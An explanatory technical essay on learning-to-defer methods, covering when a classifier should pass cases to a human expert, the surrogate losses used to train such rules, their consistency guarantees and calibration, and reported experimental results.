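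Suppose a radiologist and a model classify the same X-ray. An ideal classifier would be right 95% of the time on images like this one, the radiologist 90% and the model 80%. Deferring to the radiologist raises accuracy by ten percentage points because she makes better use of the same information.

Mozannar and Sontag describe their own chest X-ray data in similar terms. The gold-standard labels came from radiologists who looked only at the images, so a powerful enough model with enough training data could predict the labels perfectly and would not need to defer. They then covered the left side of each X-ray to test what happens when the model can't see the whole image. Accuracy fell for every method they tried, and more data would not fully restore it.

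Better models should therefore gradually remove the reason to ask people who help only because the model is weak. When people help because they know something the model hasn't been told, a better model won't make up for the missing information, although a longer form or access to the patient's file might.

### Training the parts separately or together

An obvious way to apply the optimal rule is to estimate how likely the model and the human each are to be right, then compare the estimates. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, did roughly this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They trained a neural network to make the diagnosis and did not change it afterwards. Two smaller networks then predicted, for each photograph, whether the first network would make an error and whether the doctors would.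 The system ranked the photographs by the difference between these predictions and gave the doctors those where the network's predicted chance of error most exceeded theirs.

Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the network alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of this gain came because the doctors had fewer photographs to look at, so several of them could judge each one. The gain was much larger when Raghu and colleagues ranked the photographs by the true error rates, so better predictions of who would be wrong could have helped a lot. They trained the human-error network on disagreement between doctors, so a photograph that every doctor misread in the same way would have counted as easy.

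*Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) criticizes Raghu and colleagues for keeping their diagnostic model fixed rather than training it to complement the doctors. A classifier trained without regard to the human learns to do well on average over all cases, including those the human will end up deciding. If the classifier can't be good at everything, it may be better to make it good at the cases the human finds hard.

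Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the point with two groups of people. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier can only separate the two labels with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone on everybody, its line is a compromise that works for neither group. Training it together with the rejector allows it to learn the right line for the smaller group, while the rejector sends the larger group to the expert.

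One test of the idea used 200 simulated trials. Each trial drew two groups at random, with ten features per case and 1,000 cases each for training and testing. The expert used the best possible rule for one of the groups, and both the classifier and the rejector had to be linear. The jointly trained system was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than one built from two separate confidence estimates (95% confidence interval 3.71 to 9.06). It also did about as well as a system that was given each case's group (a difference of 0.22 points, with an interval that included zero).

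These conditions suit joint training well. The classifier was too simple for the task, and the expert's strengths followed a clear boundary. The result also depends on a setting that controls how much the classifier learns from cases the expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag tried three values and reported the best, zero, which made the classifier ignore those cases. At the other two values, joint training only matched the separate design. The gain seems to have come from making the classifier specialise, which joint training alone did not achieve.

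Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much separate training can raise the error rate over joint training when there are two possible labels. They measure the complexity of a set of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. If the classifiers have VC dimension *d*, some combination of data and expert makes the error rate of separate training at least 1/(*d* + 1) higher than that of joint training. For linear classifiers with ten features, *d* is 11, so the worst-case gap is at least 8 percentage points. If *d* is 1,000, this lower bound falls to about a tenth of a point. They also prove that, for well-chosen sets of classifiers and rejectors, the worst-case gap is at most the rejectors' VC dimension divided by the classifiers'.

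Their experiment with small photographs followed the same pattern: the advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier grew. As Charusaie and colleagues point out, a large classifier might still need to defer. But it needs less information about the human during training, because it doesn't have to give up accuracy on one kind of case to gain it on another.

Whether joint or separate training works better also depends on how much data there is and how much of it the expert has judged. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the expert had answered every training case. With only 2,000 training images, the joint system reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate one 62.3%, which they attribute partly to training one network instead of two. But organisations usually have many labelled cases and only a few that a particular expert has also judged. The separate design can train its classifier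 on all of them, whereas basic joint training can use only the cases with an expert's answer. Charusaie and colleagues found that separate training did better when only a minority of cases had one.

Mozannar and Sontag had earlier tried to get around the shortage of human answers. They had answers for 5,000 images but not for another 50,000, so they trained a model to predict whether the human would have been wrong on each of those 50,000. The joint system was then right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for the separate system and 95.2% for the simulated human alone.

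The joint system also deferred far more often, on 48% of the images compared with 21% for the separate system. For every 100 images, it made 1.2 fewer errors and asked for 28 more human answers. If each human answer counts as more than about 0.04 of an error, the separate system has the lower total loss. Neither system was trained with a penalty for deferring, so a fairer comparison would adjust both, but accuracy alone clearly makes the system that defers more often look better than it is. On a set of tweets that people had labelled by offensiveness, the two designs had nearly equal accuracy, at 92.9% and 92.4% for one of the simulated experts.

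For many current systems, the choice is partly a matter of cost. Soen and colleagues leave the model fixed and learn only when to defer, because retraining a large pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive. The theory suggests that such a model loses little by not specialising, provided it is good across the whole range of cases. A fixed classifier also doesn't depend on one particular expert. If the expert in the two-group example were absent, the specialised classifier would handle the larger group poorly, because it had never learned to handle those cases.

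## How is a deferral rule trained, and what does consistency guarantee?

Joint training adjusts the classifier and the rejector together to lower the loss of the whole system. Training can't use this loss directly because it only counts errors. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's internal numbers moved slightly, then moves them in the direction that lowers it. Nearly every small change leaves the error count the same, so the calculation gives no direction to move in. For example, if a network scores a wrong answer at 2.0 and the right one at 1.8, raising the second score to 1.9 would be progress, but the network would still give the wrong answer and the count wouldn't change.

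The problem is also hard for methods that don't use gradients. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) showed that finding the best combination of classifier and rejector is computationally hard even when both are linear.

Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly with the scores. Ordinary classification usually uses cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Raising *p* from 0.40 to 0.45 lowers the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 0.80, even if some wrong answer still has a higher probability. But the rule that minimises a surrogate may not minimise the system loss.

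### A system that never deferred

Madras and colleagues based their surrogate on a mixture of experts, a design in which a gate decides how much weight to give each of several models. Here one of the "models" is the human, whom training can't change. The gate outputs a probability of deferring, π(*x*), and the loss is:

(1 − π(*x*)) · (classifier's log loss) + π(*x*) · (expert's log loss).

Mozannar and Sontag wrote their own version of this method for more than two labels and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was always right about the first *k* classes and guessed at random among all ten for the rest. The method needs a probability from the expert, but this expert gave only answers, so they set its log loss to about 0 for a right answer and log 10 (about 2.3) for a wrong one.

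For every *k* from 1 to 7, the system classified 90.4% of test images correctly, about the same as a network with no expert. At *k* = 7, the system almost never deferred to the expert, even though the expert could have classified seven of the ten classes perfectly.

Overfitting explains this. The network was large enough to memorise the training images, so its log loss on them fell to almost zero, but it still got about one in ten new images wrong. The rejector learned from the same training images, where the expert's loss was 0 or 2.3 and the classifier's was close to 0, so deferring could hardly ever lower the training loss. At *k* = 8 and 9, the rejector did defer partway through training, while the classifier was still making mistakes, and then stopped.

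Other ways of training with the same loss might avoid this. Mozannar and Sontag suggest using different data for the classifier and the rejector. The mixture loss did much better in their 200 simulated trials with two groups of people, where the linear models had little capacity to memorise, and came within about two percentage points of their own method (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 4.06).

They also found a fault that more data wouldn't fix. They analysed a version of the loss that gives the expert a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, but uses log loss for the classifier. If the classifier has learned the true class probabilities, its average log loss on a case is their entropy, −Σ<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub> log η<sub>y</sub>. The trained system therefore compares the expert's chance of error with this entropy, when it should compare it with the classifier's chance of error.

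For the client's message at the counselling service, where *disclose* has a probability of 0.7 and *withhold* 0.3, the classifier's chance of error is 0.3 but the entropy is 0.61, so the system would pass the message to someone who gets 60% of such cases wrong. With natural logarithms, entropy is always at least as large as the chance of error, so this fault can only make a system defer too often. It doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, where the system hardly deferred.

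### Deferral as one more answer

Mozannar and Sontag's own loss treats deferral as an extra class. For *K* labels, the network produces *K* + 1 scores, one for each label and one for deferring, and the system chooses the option with the highest score. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Here, *p*<sub>y</sub> is the output for label *y*, and *q* is the output for deferring.

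They derived the loss by assigning a cost to each of the *K* + 1 choices. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, later gave a derivation that is easier to follow. With one expert, the system loss on a single case can be written as:

1{choice ≠ *y*} + 1{*m* = *y*} · 1{choice ≠ defer} − 1{*m* = *y*}.

If the system chooses a label, the second and third terms cancel, leaving the first term, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the system defers, the first term is 1, because deferring isn't a label and so can't equal *y*, and the second is 0. The loss is then 1 − 1{*m* = *y*}, which is 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 when she is right.

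The last term doesn't depend on what the system chooses, so training can ignore it. The other two are ordinary classification errors. One has the label as its target, and the other has "defer" as its target but counts only when the expert is right. Replacing each error with a cross-entropy gives Mozannar and Sontag's loss:

−log *p*<sub>y</sub> − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *q*.

To train a deferral rule, a programmer who already has a classifier needs to add one output and change the loss. The training data have to record whether the expert was right, but they don't need to include her wrong answers.

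When the expert was wrong about a training case, the second term disappears, and the network learns the label as usual. When she was right, the label and deferral compete, and the loss for that case is lowest when each has an output of ½. A network that has memorised every label can therefore still lower its loss by keeping *q* high where the expert is right, which it could not do under the mixture loss.

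The next step is to find the outputs that minimise the average loss over all cases that look like *x*. The label is *y* with probability η<sub>y</sub>, and the expert is right with probability α, so the expected loss is:

−Σ<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub> log *p*<sub>y</sub> − α log *q*.

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + α, because the class probabilities add up to 1. The derivative with respect to the score for label *y* is (1 + α)*p*<sub>y</sub> − η<sub>y</sub>, and the derivative with respect to the deferral score is (1 + α)*q* − α. Setting both to zero gives the best outputs:

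*p*<sub>y</sub> = η<sub>y</sub> / (1 + α)  and  *q* = α / (1 + α).

The loss is convex in the scores, meaning that every local minimum is a global minimum, so this point minimizes the loss. All the outputs share the same denominator, so the deferral output is at least as large as every label's output exactly when α ≥ max<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub>, which is the Bayes-optimal rule.

Suppose another message reaches the counselling service, and *disclose* has a probability of 0.6, *withhold* 0.4, and the safeguarding lead is right about such messages 80% of the time. The denominator is 1.8, so the best outputs are about 0.33 for *disclose* (0.6/1.8), 0.22 for *withhold* (0.4/1.8) and 0.44 for deferring (0.8/1.8). Deferring has the largest output, so the assistant defers to her. If she were right only half the time, the denominator would be 1.5 and the outputs about 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the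 assistant would answer *disclose*.

Charusaie and colleagues extended the method to a family of losses. A designer can take any consistent loss for ordinary classification with *K* + 1 classes, apply it to the label, and apply it again to "defer" whenever the expert is right. The result is a consistent loss for deferral.

### What Bayes consistency promises

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, define Bayes consistency in terms of limits. Write *S* for a system's expected surrogate loss and *L* for its system loss, and write *S*\* and *L*\* for the lowest values that any function at all could achieve. A surrogate is Bayes consistent if, for every series of systems *g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub>, *g*<sub>3</sub> and so on:

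*S*(*g*<sub>n</sub>) − *S*\* → 0  implies  *L*(*g*<sub>n</sub>) − *L*\* → 0.

If training reduces the surrogate loss to its lowest possible value, the system loss also reaches its own lowest possible value. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for their surrogate loss.

The guarantee covers *all* functions because the proof finds the best outputs for each *x* separately. This requires a system that can change its outputs for one case without changing the others. But a real network has a limited size, and similar cases share most of the calculation. Mao and colleagues (2024) point out that within a limited set of functions, minimising this loss can miss a perfect system even when the set contains one, so the loss isn't realizable consistent.

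Training also has to reach the minimum. The loss is convex in the scores but generally not in the neural network's weights, so gradient descent may stop at a higher loss. *S* is an average over the true distribution of cases, labels and expert answers, which a finite training set only approximates. That distribution, including how the expert behaves, must also stay the same once the system is in use.

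Even then, *L*\* may not be low. If the classifier and the expert are both no better than chance, a consistent method will converge to a system that is no better than chance.

In their 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues had already proved a bound that says how close is close enough. It can apply to a limited set of functions, provided the best surrogate loss within the set is as low as the best overall. With one expert and the loss above, the bound is:

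*L* − *L*\* ≤ 2√2 · √(*S* − *S*\*).

To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best possible, training must bring the surrogate loss within about 0.00001 of its minimum. For the message with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the minimum is about 1.91, so no developer could check for a gap that small in practice. But the bound describes the worst case, and a system can choose well without meeting it. In the same example, the system makes the right choice as long as the deferral output is the largest of the three.

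Consistency also doesn't favour joint training over separate training. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that a system is consistent too if it estimates the classifier's and the expert's chances of being right separately and then compares them. If a jointly trained system does better in an experiment, the reason must be something the theorem doesn't cover, such as how limited data or a limited network affects each method.

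### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Mozannar and Sontag compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same simulated expert. They kept the network small and left out altered copies of the training images, which are commonly added to improve accuracy, because they wanted to compare the methods rather than set an accuracy record.

They also tried their loss with a weight *w* on the label's log term whenever the expert is right. This is the setting that mattered so much in the two-group trials. A weight below 1 makes the network put less effort into learning labels the expert already knows, and makes it defer more. The loss is Bayes consistent only when *w* = 1. The table shows the percentage of test images that each system got right:

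| Classes the expert knows | Mixture loss | Separate estimates | Joint loss, *w* = 1 | Joint loss, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| 8 | 94.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
| 9 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 99.0 |

Averaged over all ten values of *k*, the consistent joint loss beat separate estimates by about 0.45 percentage points. The inconsistent version with *w* = 0.5 beat separate estimates by about 1 point, and it did better than the consistent version for every *k* from 1 to 9. When the expert knew eight or nine classes, separate estimates did slightly better than the consistent joint loss. The table gives no error ranges, so some of these gaps may be noise.

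The inconsistent loss probably did better because it suited this expert. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on some kind of case and the expert 70%, whatever the label is. With *w* = 0.5, the weight on the leading label is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.585, which is less than the 0.7 on deferral, so the system gives the case to the less accurate expert. This bias did little harm on CIFAR-10 because the expert was perfect on the classes it knew, so deferring those images too readily did not reduce accuracy. A real radiologist who is right 70% of the time on some kind of scan would be a harder test.

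The joint loss had a much larger advantage in the test with only 2,000 training images and *k* = 5 (70.12% against 62.33%). But the system trained with it answered only 36% of the images itself and left the rest to the expert, while the separate system answered 73%. The expert knew only half the classes, so under the joint loss it had to guess on at least 14 of every 100 images.

Part of the gain came from the images each system classified itself, where the joint system was right 72% of the time and the separate one 59%. Per 100 images, the joint system made about 8 fewer errors but deferred 37 more images to the expert, so it would be worse overall if a deferral were more than about a fifth as bad as an error. When both systems were trained on all 50,000 images, they had nearly the same coverage, and the joint system's lead shrank to 0.9 points.

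The expert in these experiments was simulated, and its accuracy depended on the image's class, which a network can learn to predict from the image. But a doctor's mistakes may depend on things the image doesn't show, such as how long she has been on shift.

### An expert who is right 150% of the time

The rule depends only on whether α is larger than the highest class probability. But the operator often needs the value of α itself, for example to subtract a consultation fee or to warn a doctor that she is about to receive cases that doctors often get wrong.

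At the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, *q* = α/(1 + α). Solving for α gives:

α = *q* / (1 − *q*).

In the worked example, *q* was 4/9, and (4/9)/(5/9) recovers α = 0.8, the probability that the expert is right. Since α can't exceed 1, the formula only makes sense when *q* is at most ½, but the softmax doesn't enforce this limit. If a trained network outputs *q* = 0.6, the formula gives an impossible probability of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

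Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, checked how often this happens. They trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert that was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate of α was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

Even when these estimates are rounded down to 1, the system assigns a 100% chance of being right to an expert whose true chance is at most 75%. After rounding, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the estimated probability and how often the expert was right, was 7.58%.

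Using *q* directly as the estimate was worse, giving a calibration error of 37% in a test with an expert that was perfect on seven classes. This error follows from the formula, because a perfect expert has α = 1 and the best *q* is then only ½.

These results don't contradict the consistency theorem, since at the exact minimum *q* never exceeds ½ and the formula gives the right α. But the theorem doesn't establish what the outputs mean away from that minimum, where trained networks usually end up. Such a system may still defer the right cases, but relying on its estimate of α can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the true α is 0.75, the classifier is right 65% of the time, and consulting the expert carries a penalty of 0.2. The system should answer, because 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, which is less than 0.65. With an estimate of 1.5, even rounded down to 1, it would defer.

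### Two repairs

Verma and Nalisnick's solution was to drop the softmax and turn each of the *K* + 1 scores into its own yes-or-no question. With φ(*z*) = log(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which is small when *z* is large and positive, their one-vs-all loss is:

φ(*g*<sub>y</sub>) + Σ<sub>y′≠y</sub> φ(−*g*<sub>y′</sub>) + 1{*m* = *y*} · φ(*g*<sub>⊥</sub>) + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · φ(−*g*<sub>⊥</sub>).

Here *g*<sub>y</sub> is the score for label *y* and *g*<sub>⊥</sub> is the score for deferring. The first two terms push the right label's score up and the other labels' scores down. The last two terms push the deferral score up when the expert is right and down when she is wrong, so this score predicts whether she will be right. The estimate of α is 1/(1 + e<sup>−g<sub>⊥</sub></sup>), which always lies between 0 and 1.

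The decision rule still picks the highest score. When the loss is at its minimum, each score is the log-odds of its own probability, so the highest score corresponds to the highest probability. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an α of 0.8, the scores are about 0.41, −0.41 and 1.39. The third is the highest, so the system defers. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this loss is also Bayes consistent, again only when all functions are allowed.

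On CIFAR-10, the one-vs-all loss cut the calibration error from 7.58% to 3.01%. Another test used photographs of skin lesions, with a neural network that could see the patient's details standing in for the doctor. The measured distance between the predicted and actual distributions of the expert's errors was 26.72 with the softmax loss and 8.02 with the one-vs-all loss. Accuracy with the one-vs-all loss was about the same or slightly better.

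Low calibration error doesn't by itself make an estimate useful for deferral. The simulated expert was 75% accurate on some images and 20% accurate on others, which came to 47.5% overall. A system that gave α = 0.475 for every image would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help it choose which images to hand over.

The one-vs-all loss has its own drawback, which is that it estimates each label's probability separately, so the estimates may not add up to 1. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argued that giving up the softmax was unnecessary. They traced the impossible probabilities to symmetry, meaning that the loss treats all *K* + 1 outputs alike, even though the class probabilities must add up to 1 and α can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of them. They proved that any loss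 in Charusaie and colleagues' family has the same problem if it is built from a symmetric classification loss, with or without a softmax.

Their alternative, the asymmetric softmax, calculates the class probabilities from the label scores alone:

*p*<sub>y</sub> = exp(*g*<sub>y</sub>) / Σ<sub>y′</sub> exp(*g*<sub>y′</sub>).

The estimate of α uses the deferral score and every label score except the highest:

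*a* = exp(*g*<sub>⊥</sub>) / (exp(*g*<sub>⊥</sub>) + Σ<sub>y′</sub> exp(*g*<sub>y′</sub>) − max<sub>y′</sub> exp(*g*<sub>y′</sub>)).

Leaving the highest label score out of the denominator of *a* does not change the decision rule. Let *T* be the exponential of the highest label score, *R* the sum of the exponentials of the other label scores, and *D* the exponential of the deferral score. The highest class probability is then *T*/(*T* + *R*), and *a* is *D*/(*D* + *R*). *a* is larger than the highest class probability exactly when *D* is larger than *T*, so picking the highest score still means picking the highest probability. In the running example, *T* = 0.6, *R* = 0.4 and *D* = 1.6 give a class probability of 0.6 and an *a* of 1.6/2.0 = 0.8.

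The loss adds ordinary cross-entropy for the label to a yes-or-no loss for whether the expert was right:

−log *p*<sub>y</sub> − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *a* − 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · log(1 − *a*).

Cao and colleagues proved that this loss is Bayes consistent and that its minimum gives the true class probabilities and the true α without any conversion. They compared it with the two earlier losses on several tasks, rounding the symmetric softmax's impossible estimates down to 1. The CIFAR-100 experts were simulated. For the other two tasks, the expert's answers came from information about human annotators that accompanies the data. The table shows calibration errors for α, in percent:

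| Task | Symmetric softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, expert 94% right on 60 classes | 11.10 | 7.34 | 5.96 |
| CIFAR-100, expert 75% right on 60 classes | 18.70 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| Hate speech | 3.95 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H (photographs of objects) | 22.92 | 11.57 | 8.13 |

The one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax both improved on the symmetric softmax in every comparison, and the difference between the two was small relative to that improvement. With an expert who knew only 20 CIFAR-100 classes and was right about them 94% of the time, the one-vs-all loss had a slightly lower calibration error than the asymmetric softmax (4.35% against 4.63%).

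The choice of loss had a larger effect on how much work the humans got. In the first row of the table, the symmetric softmax deferred about 60% of the images and had an error rate of 18.7%, while the asymmetric softmax deferred 15% and had an error rate of 19.3%. On the hate speech data, the asymmetric softmax had both a lower error rate (8.1% against 8.7%) and higher coverage (82% against 70%).

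Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) separate the two estimates completely in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. They point out that consistency describes what a loss would learn at its minimum, but not how training gets there. In the asymmetric softmax, the label scores also appear in the formula for *a*, so an update meant to correct the estimate of the expert can disturb the classifier. They instead use an ordinary softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, with no shared scores. The system then compares the resulting probabilities. They proved that this loss is also Bayes consistent, although most of their experiments are about choosing among several experts.

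With one expert, this resembles the older design of estimating the two chances separately and comparing them, except that both outputs can share the body of one network. The label output learns from every case in the same way, whether or not the expert could have handled it. Soen and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train a deferral score. An operator can later move the score's threshold to change how many cases reach the human.

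## Why can a consistent method still learn a bad rule?

Bayes consistency guarantees the best deferral rule only if the system can represent any function, training reaches the lowest possible surrogate loss, and the data are enough to determine the true distribution of cases, labels and expert answers. Real systems don't fully meet any of these conditions. For example, a hospital with a few thousand labelled scans may choose a linear model, which can't represent every function, because it needs less data.

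### A perfect system that training misses

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues gave a simple example in *Who Should Predict?*. Cases are points with one of two labels. The expert is always right on one side of a straight boundary. She makes mistakes on the other side, but there a second straight boundary separates the two labels perfectly. A linear rejector and a linear classifier, combined with the expert, could therefore get every case right.

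A surrogate loss is realizable consistent if minimising it within a set of systems gives zero error whenever the set contains a system with zero error. Mozannar and Sontag's loss and the one-vs-all loss are both Bayes consistent, but neither has this property. On simulated data where a zero-error system existed, systems trained with these losses reached 89.1% and 91.8% accuracy, respectively. The mixture loss, which is realizable consistent but not Bayes consistent, reached 99.2% in the results table of Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, although they write that all earlier approaches failed in this setting. The same loss never learned to defer on CIFAR-10.

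They also constructed an example to show what goes wrong with Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The system has a score for each of three labels and one for deferring, and it can raise each score on only one kind of case:

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | A | Always right |
| 2 | 25% | B | Always wrong |
| 3 | 12.5% | A | Always wrong |
| 4 | 25% | C | Always wrong |

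A perfect system defers on kind 1 and uses its score for A on kind 3. But the loss also penalises a low output for the right label on cases that go to the expert. On kind 1, the loss is lowest when A and deferral each have an output of ½, which requires using the score for A there. Because kind 1 is three times as common as kind 3, moving the score from kind 3 to kind 1 lowers the overall loss. The system then has to guess among three labels on kind 3, and gets about 8% of all cases wrong.

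### The exact solution and its cost

If one straight boundary separates two labels perfectly, a computer can find it quickly by linear programming. Finding a perfect pair of boundaries for deferral is much harder. *Who Should Predict?* proves that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50% in cases where a perfect pair exists. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly by a randomised algorithm, which most complexity theorists doubt.

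The proof starts from an older problem, in which each point is labelled 1 if it passes two linear tests and 0 otherwise, and the task is to recover the tests from the labelled points. Khot and Saket had shown in 2011 that doing even slightly better than chance is hard. The proof adds an expert who always answers 0. The classifier applies the first test, and the rejector defers every point that fails the second. Deferred points get the expert's 0 and the rest get the classifier's answer, so the final answer is 1 exactly when a point passes both tests. A fast method for training linear deferral systems would therefore also solve the older problem.

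This is a worst-case result, and ordinary data may be much easier. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues also gave an exact algorithm, which can be slow. It uses a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the conditions are linear. For training case *i*, *r*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the system defers, and *t*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the classifier is wrong. The error count contains the product (1 − *r*<sub>i</sub>)*t*<sub>i</sub>, which isn't linear. But when both variables are 0 or 1, the product equals max(0, *t*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>), which linear conditions can express. More linear conditions tie the variables to the two boundaries. A commercial solver can then minimise the actual number of training errors, without a surrogate. An operator can also add limits, such as a maximum share of deferred cases or equal error rates for two groups.

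In one test with 1,000 noisy training cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact algorithm reached 11.2%, and the best earlier method 21.4%. The algorithm missed the optimum because the pair with the fewest training errors isn't necessarily the best on new cases. The program has two yes-or-no variables for every training case, so 50,000 images would need 100,000 variables. Running time grows with the training set, which limits the method to moderately sized problems.

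### A loss without the extra penalty

For larger problems, they proposed a surrogate called RealizableSurrogate. With *p*<sub>y</sub> as the output for the right label and *q* as the output for deferring, it is:

−2 log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>y</sub> + 1{*m* = *y*} · *q*).

Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds two logarithms, whereas this one takes the logarithm of a sum. When the expert is wrong, the loss depends only on *p*<sub>y</sub>, as in ordinary classification. When she is right, the loss is zero whenever *p*<sub>y</sub> and *q* add up to 1, regardless of how the total is split between them. In the example with four kinds of case, this loss no longer penalizes a perfect system for its low output for A on kind 1.

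The proof of realizable consistency first shows that the surrogate loss is never lower than the system loss. If the final answer is wrong, the sum inside the logarithm is at most ⅔, so the surrogate loss is at least −2 log<sub>2</sub>(⅔), or about 1.17. Multiplying all of a perfect system's scores by a larger and larger number leaves its decisions unchanged, but its surrogate loss falls towards 0. The lowest possible surrogate loss is therefore 0, and a system that attains it can't make errors. The proof works only if the set of systems includes scaled copies of its members, as it does for linear models and many neural networks.

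The loss isn't convex, so gradient descent may get stuck. A convex loss with this guarantee would contradict the hardness theorem. On the simulated linear data, gradient descent still found systems with no training errors. In the test with noisy data, RealizableSurrogate had an error rate of 17.8%, between those of the exact algorithm and the best earlier method.

The gains on real data were small. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues used a version that mixes in ordinary cross-entropy so that the classifier also learns from cases the expert can handle. This change gives up the guarantee. Across nine tasks with human answers, their version had the highest accuracy on three. A single threshold on the classifier's confidence was best on four, by less than a percentage point each time. On two further chest X-ray tasks, no method beat the human alone. They recommend trying separate estimates of the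 classifier's and the expert's accuracy before more elaborate methods.

### Can one loss have both guarantees?

*Who Should Predict?* left open whether RealizableSurrogate is also Bayes consistent, and whether any loss can have both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) answered with a family of losses. Each applies a decreasing function to *p*<sub>y</sub> when the expert is wrong and to *p*<sub>y</sub> + *q* when she is right. A logarithm gives RealizableSurrogate, apart from a constant factor. The function 1 − *t* gives:

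1 − *p*<sub>y</sub> − 1{*m* = *y*} · *q*.

Averaged over all cases that look like *x*, this becomes:

1 − Σ<sub>y</sub> η<sub>y</sub> *p*<sub>y</sub> − α*q*.

This loss is the error rate of a system that picks an option at random, using its outputs as the probabilities. Its average is lowest when the system puts all its output on the option with the largest value among the class probabilities and α, which is the Bayes-optimal rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that this loss is also realizable consistent, so one loss can have both guarantees. Both still hold when deferral also carries a consultation fee.

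They also gave a proof that RealizableSurrogate is Bayes consistent when there is no fee, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose *disclose* has a 0.6 probability of being correct for some message to the counselling service, and the safeguarding lead always answers *disclose* to messages like it. The average loss is lowest when the outputs for *disclose* and deferring add up to 0.6 and the output for *withhold* is 0.4. If the outputs are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the assistant answers *withhold* because it has the highest output. That answer is wrong 60% of the time, while answering *disclose* or deferring would be wrong only 40% of the time.

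The fault remains even when the minimum is unique. If the lead is right 65% of the time whichever label is correct, the best outputs are about 0.45 for *disclose*, 0.26 for *withhold* and 0.29 for deferring. The assistant therefore answers *disclose*, even though the lead is more likely to be right.

The 1 − *t* loss avoids this fault, but training with it can be slow. When the output for the right label is only 0.01, a small increase in that label's score lowers this loss about a hundred times less than it lowers a logarithmic loss, so a network that starts out confidently wrong gets little correction.

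Both kinds of consistency describe what happens at the minimum. An *H*-consistency bound also covers systems that fall short of it, where *H* is the set of systems the developer can train. Write *L*\*<sub>H</sub> and *S*\*<sub>H</sub> for the lowest system loss and surrogate loss within that set. The bound has the form:

*L* − *L*\*<sub>H</sub> + *M*<sub>L</sub> ≤ Γ(*S* − *S*\*<sub>H</sub> + *M*<sub>S</sub>).

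Γ is a function that starts at 0 and never decreases. The *M* terms measure how much lower the loss could be if the developer could use a different member of *H* for every case. They are zero when *H* contains all functions. For the 1 − *t* loss with *K* labels, the bound then becomes *L* − *L*\* ≤ (*K* + 1)(*S* − *S*\*). With ten labels, bringing the surrogate within about 0.0009 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the best. Under the bound for Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the same guarantee required bringing the surrogate within about 0.00001 of its minimum.

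In ordinary classification with common losses, *M*<sub>S</sub> is zero whenever *H* contains a perfect classifier, so a bound of this kind implies realizable consistency. In deferral, however, *M*<sub>S</sub> can be above zero even when *H* contains a perfect system. In the example with four kinds of case, no single system minimizes Mozannar and Sontag's loss on both kind 1 and kind 3. The bound therefore allows errors that a perfect system would avoid.

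These theoretical differences hardly showed up in accuracy. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared losses on hate speech, predictions of reoffending and CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs labelled by people. The better of their two new losses was more accurate than the best older one by 0.02, 0.16 and 0.05 percentage points, all less than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10H, though, the new system classified 77% of the photographs itself, compared with 66% for the most accurate older system.

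### Underfitting when the expert charges a fee

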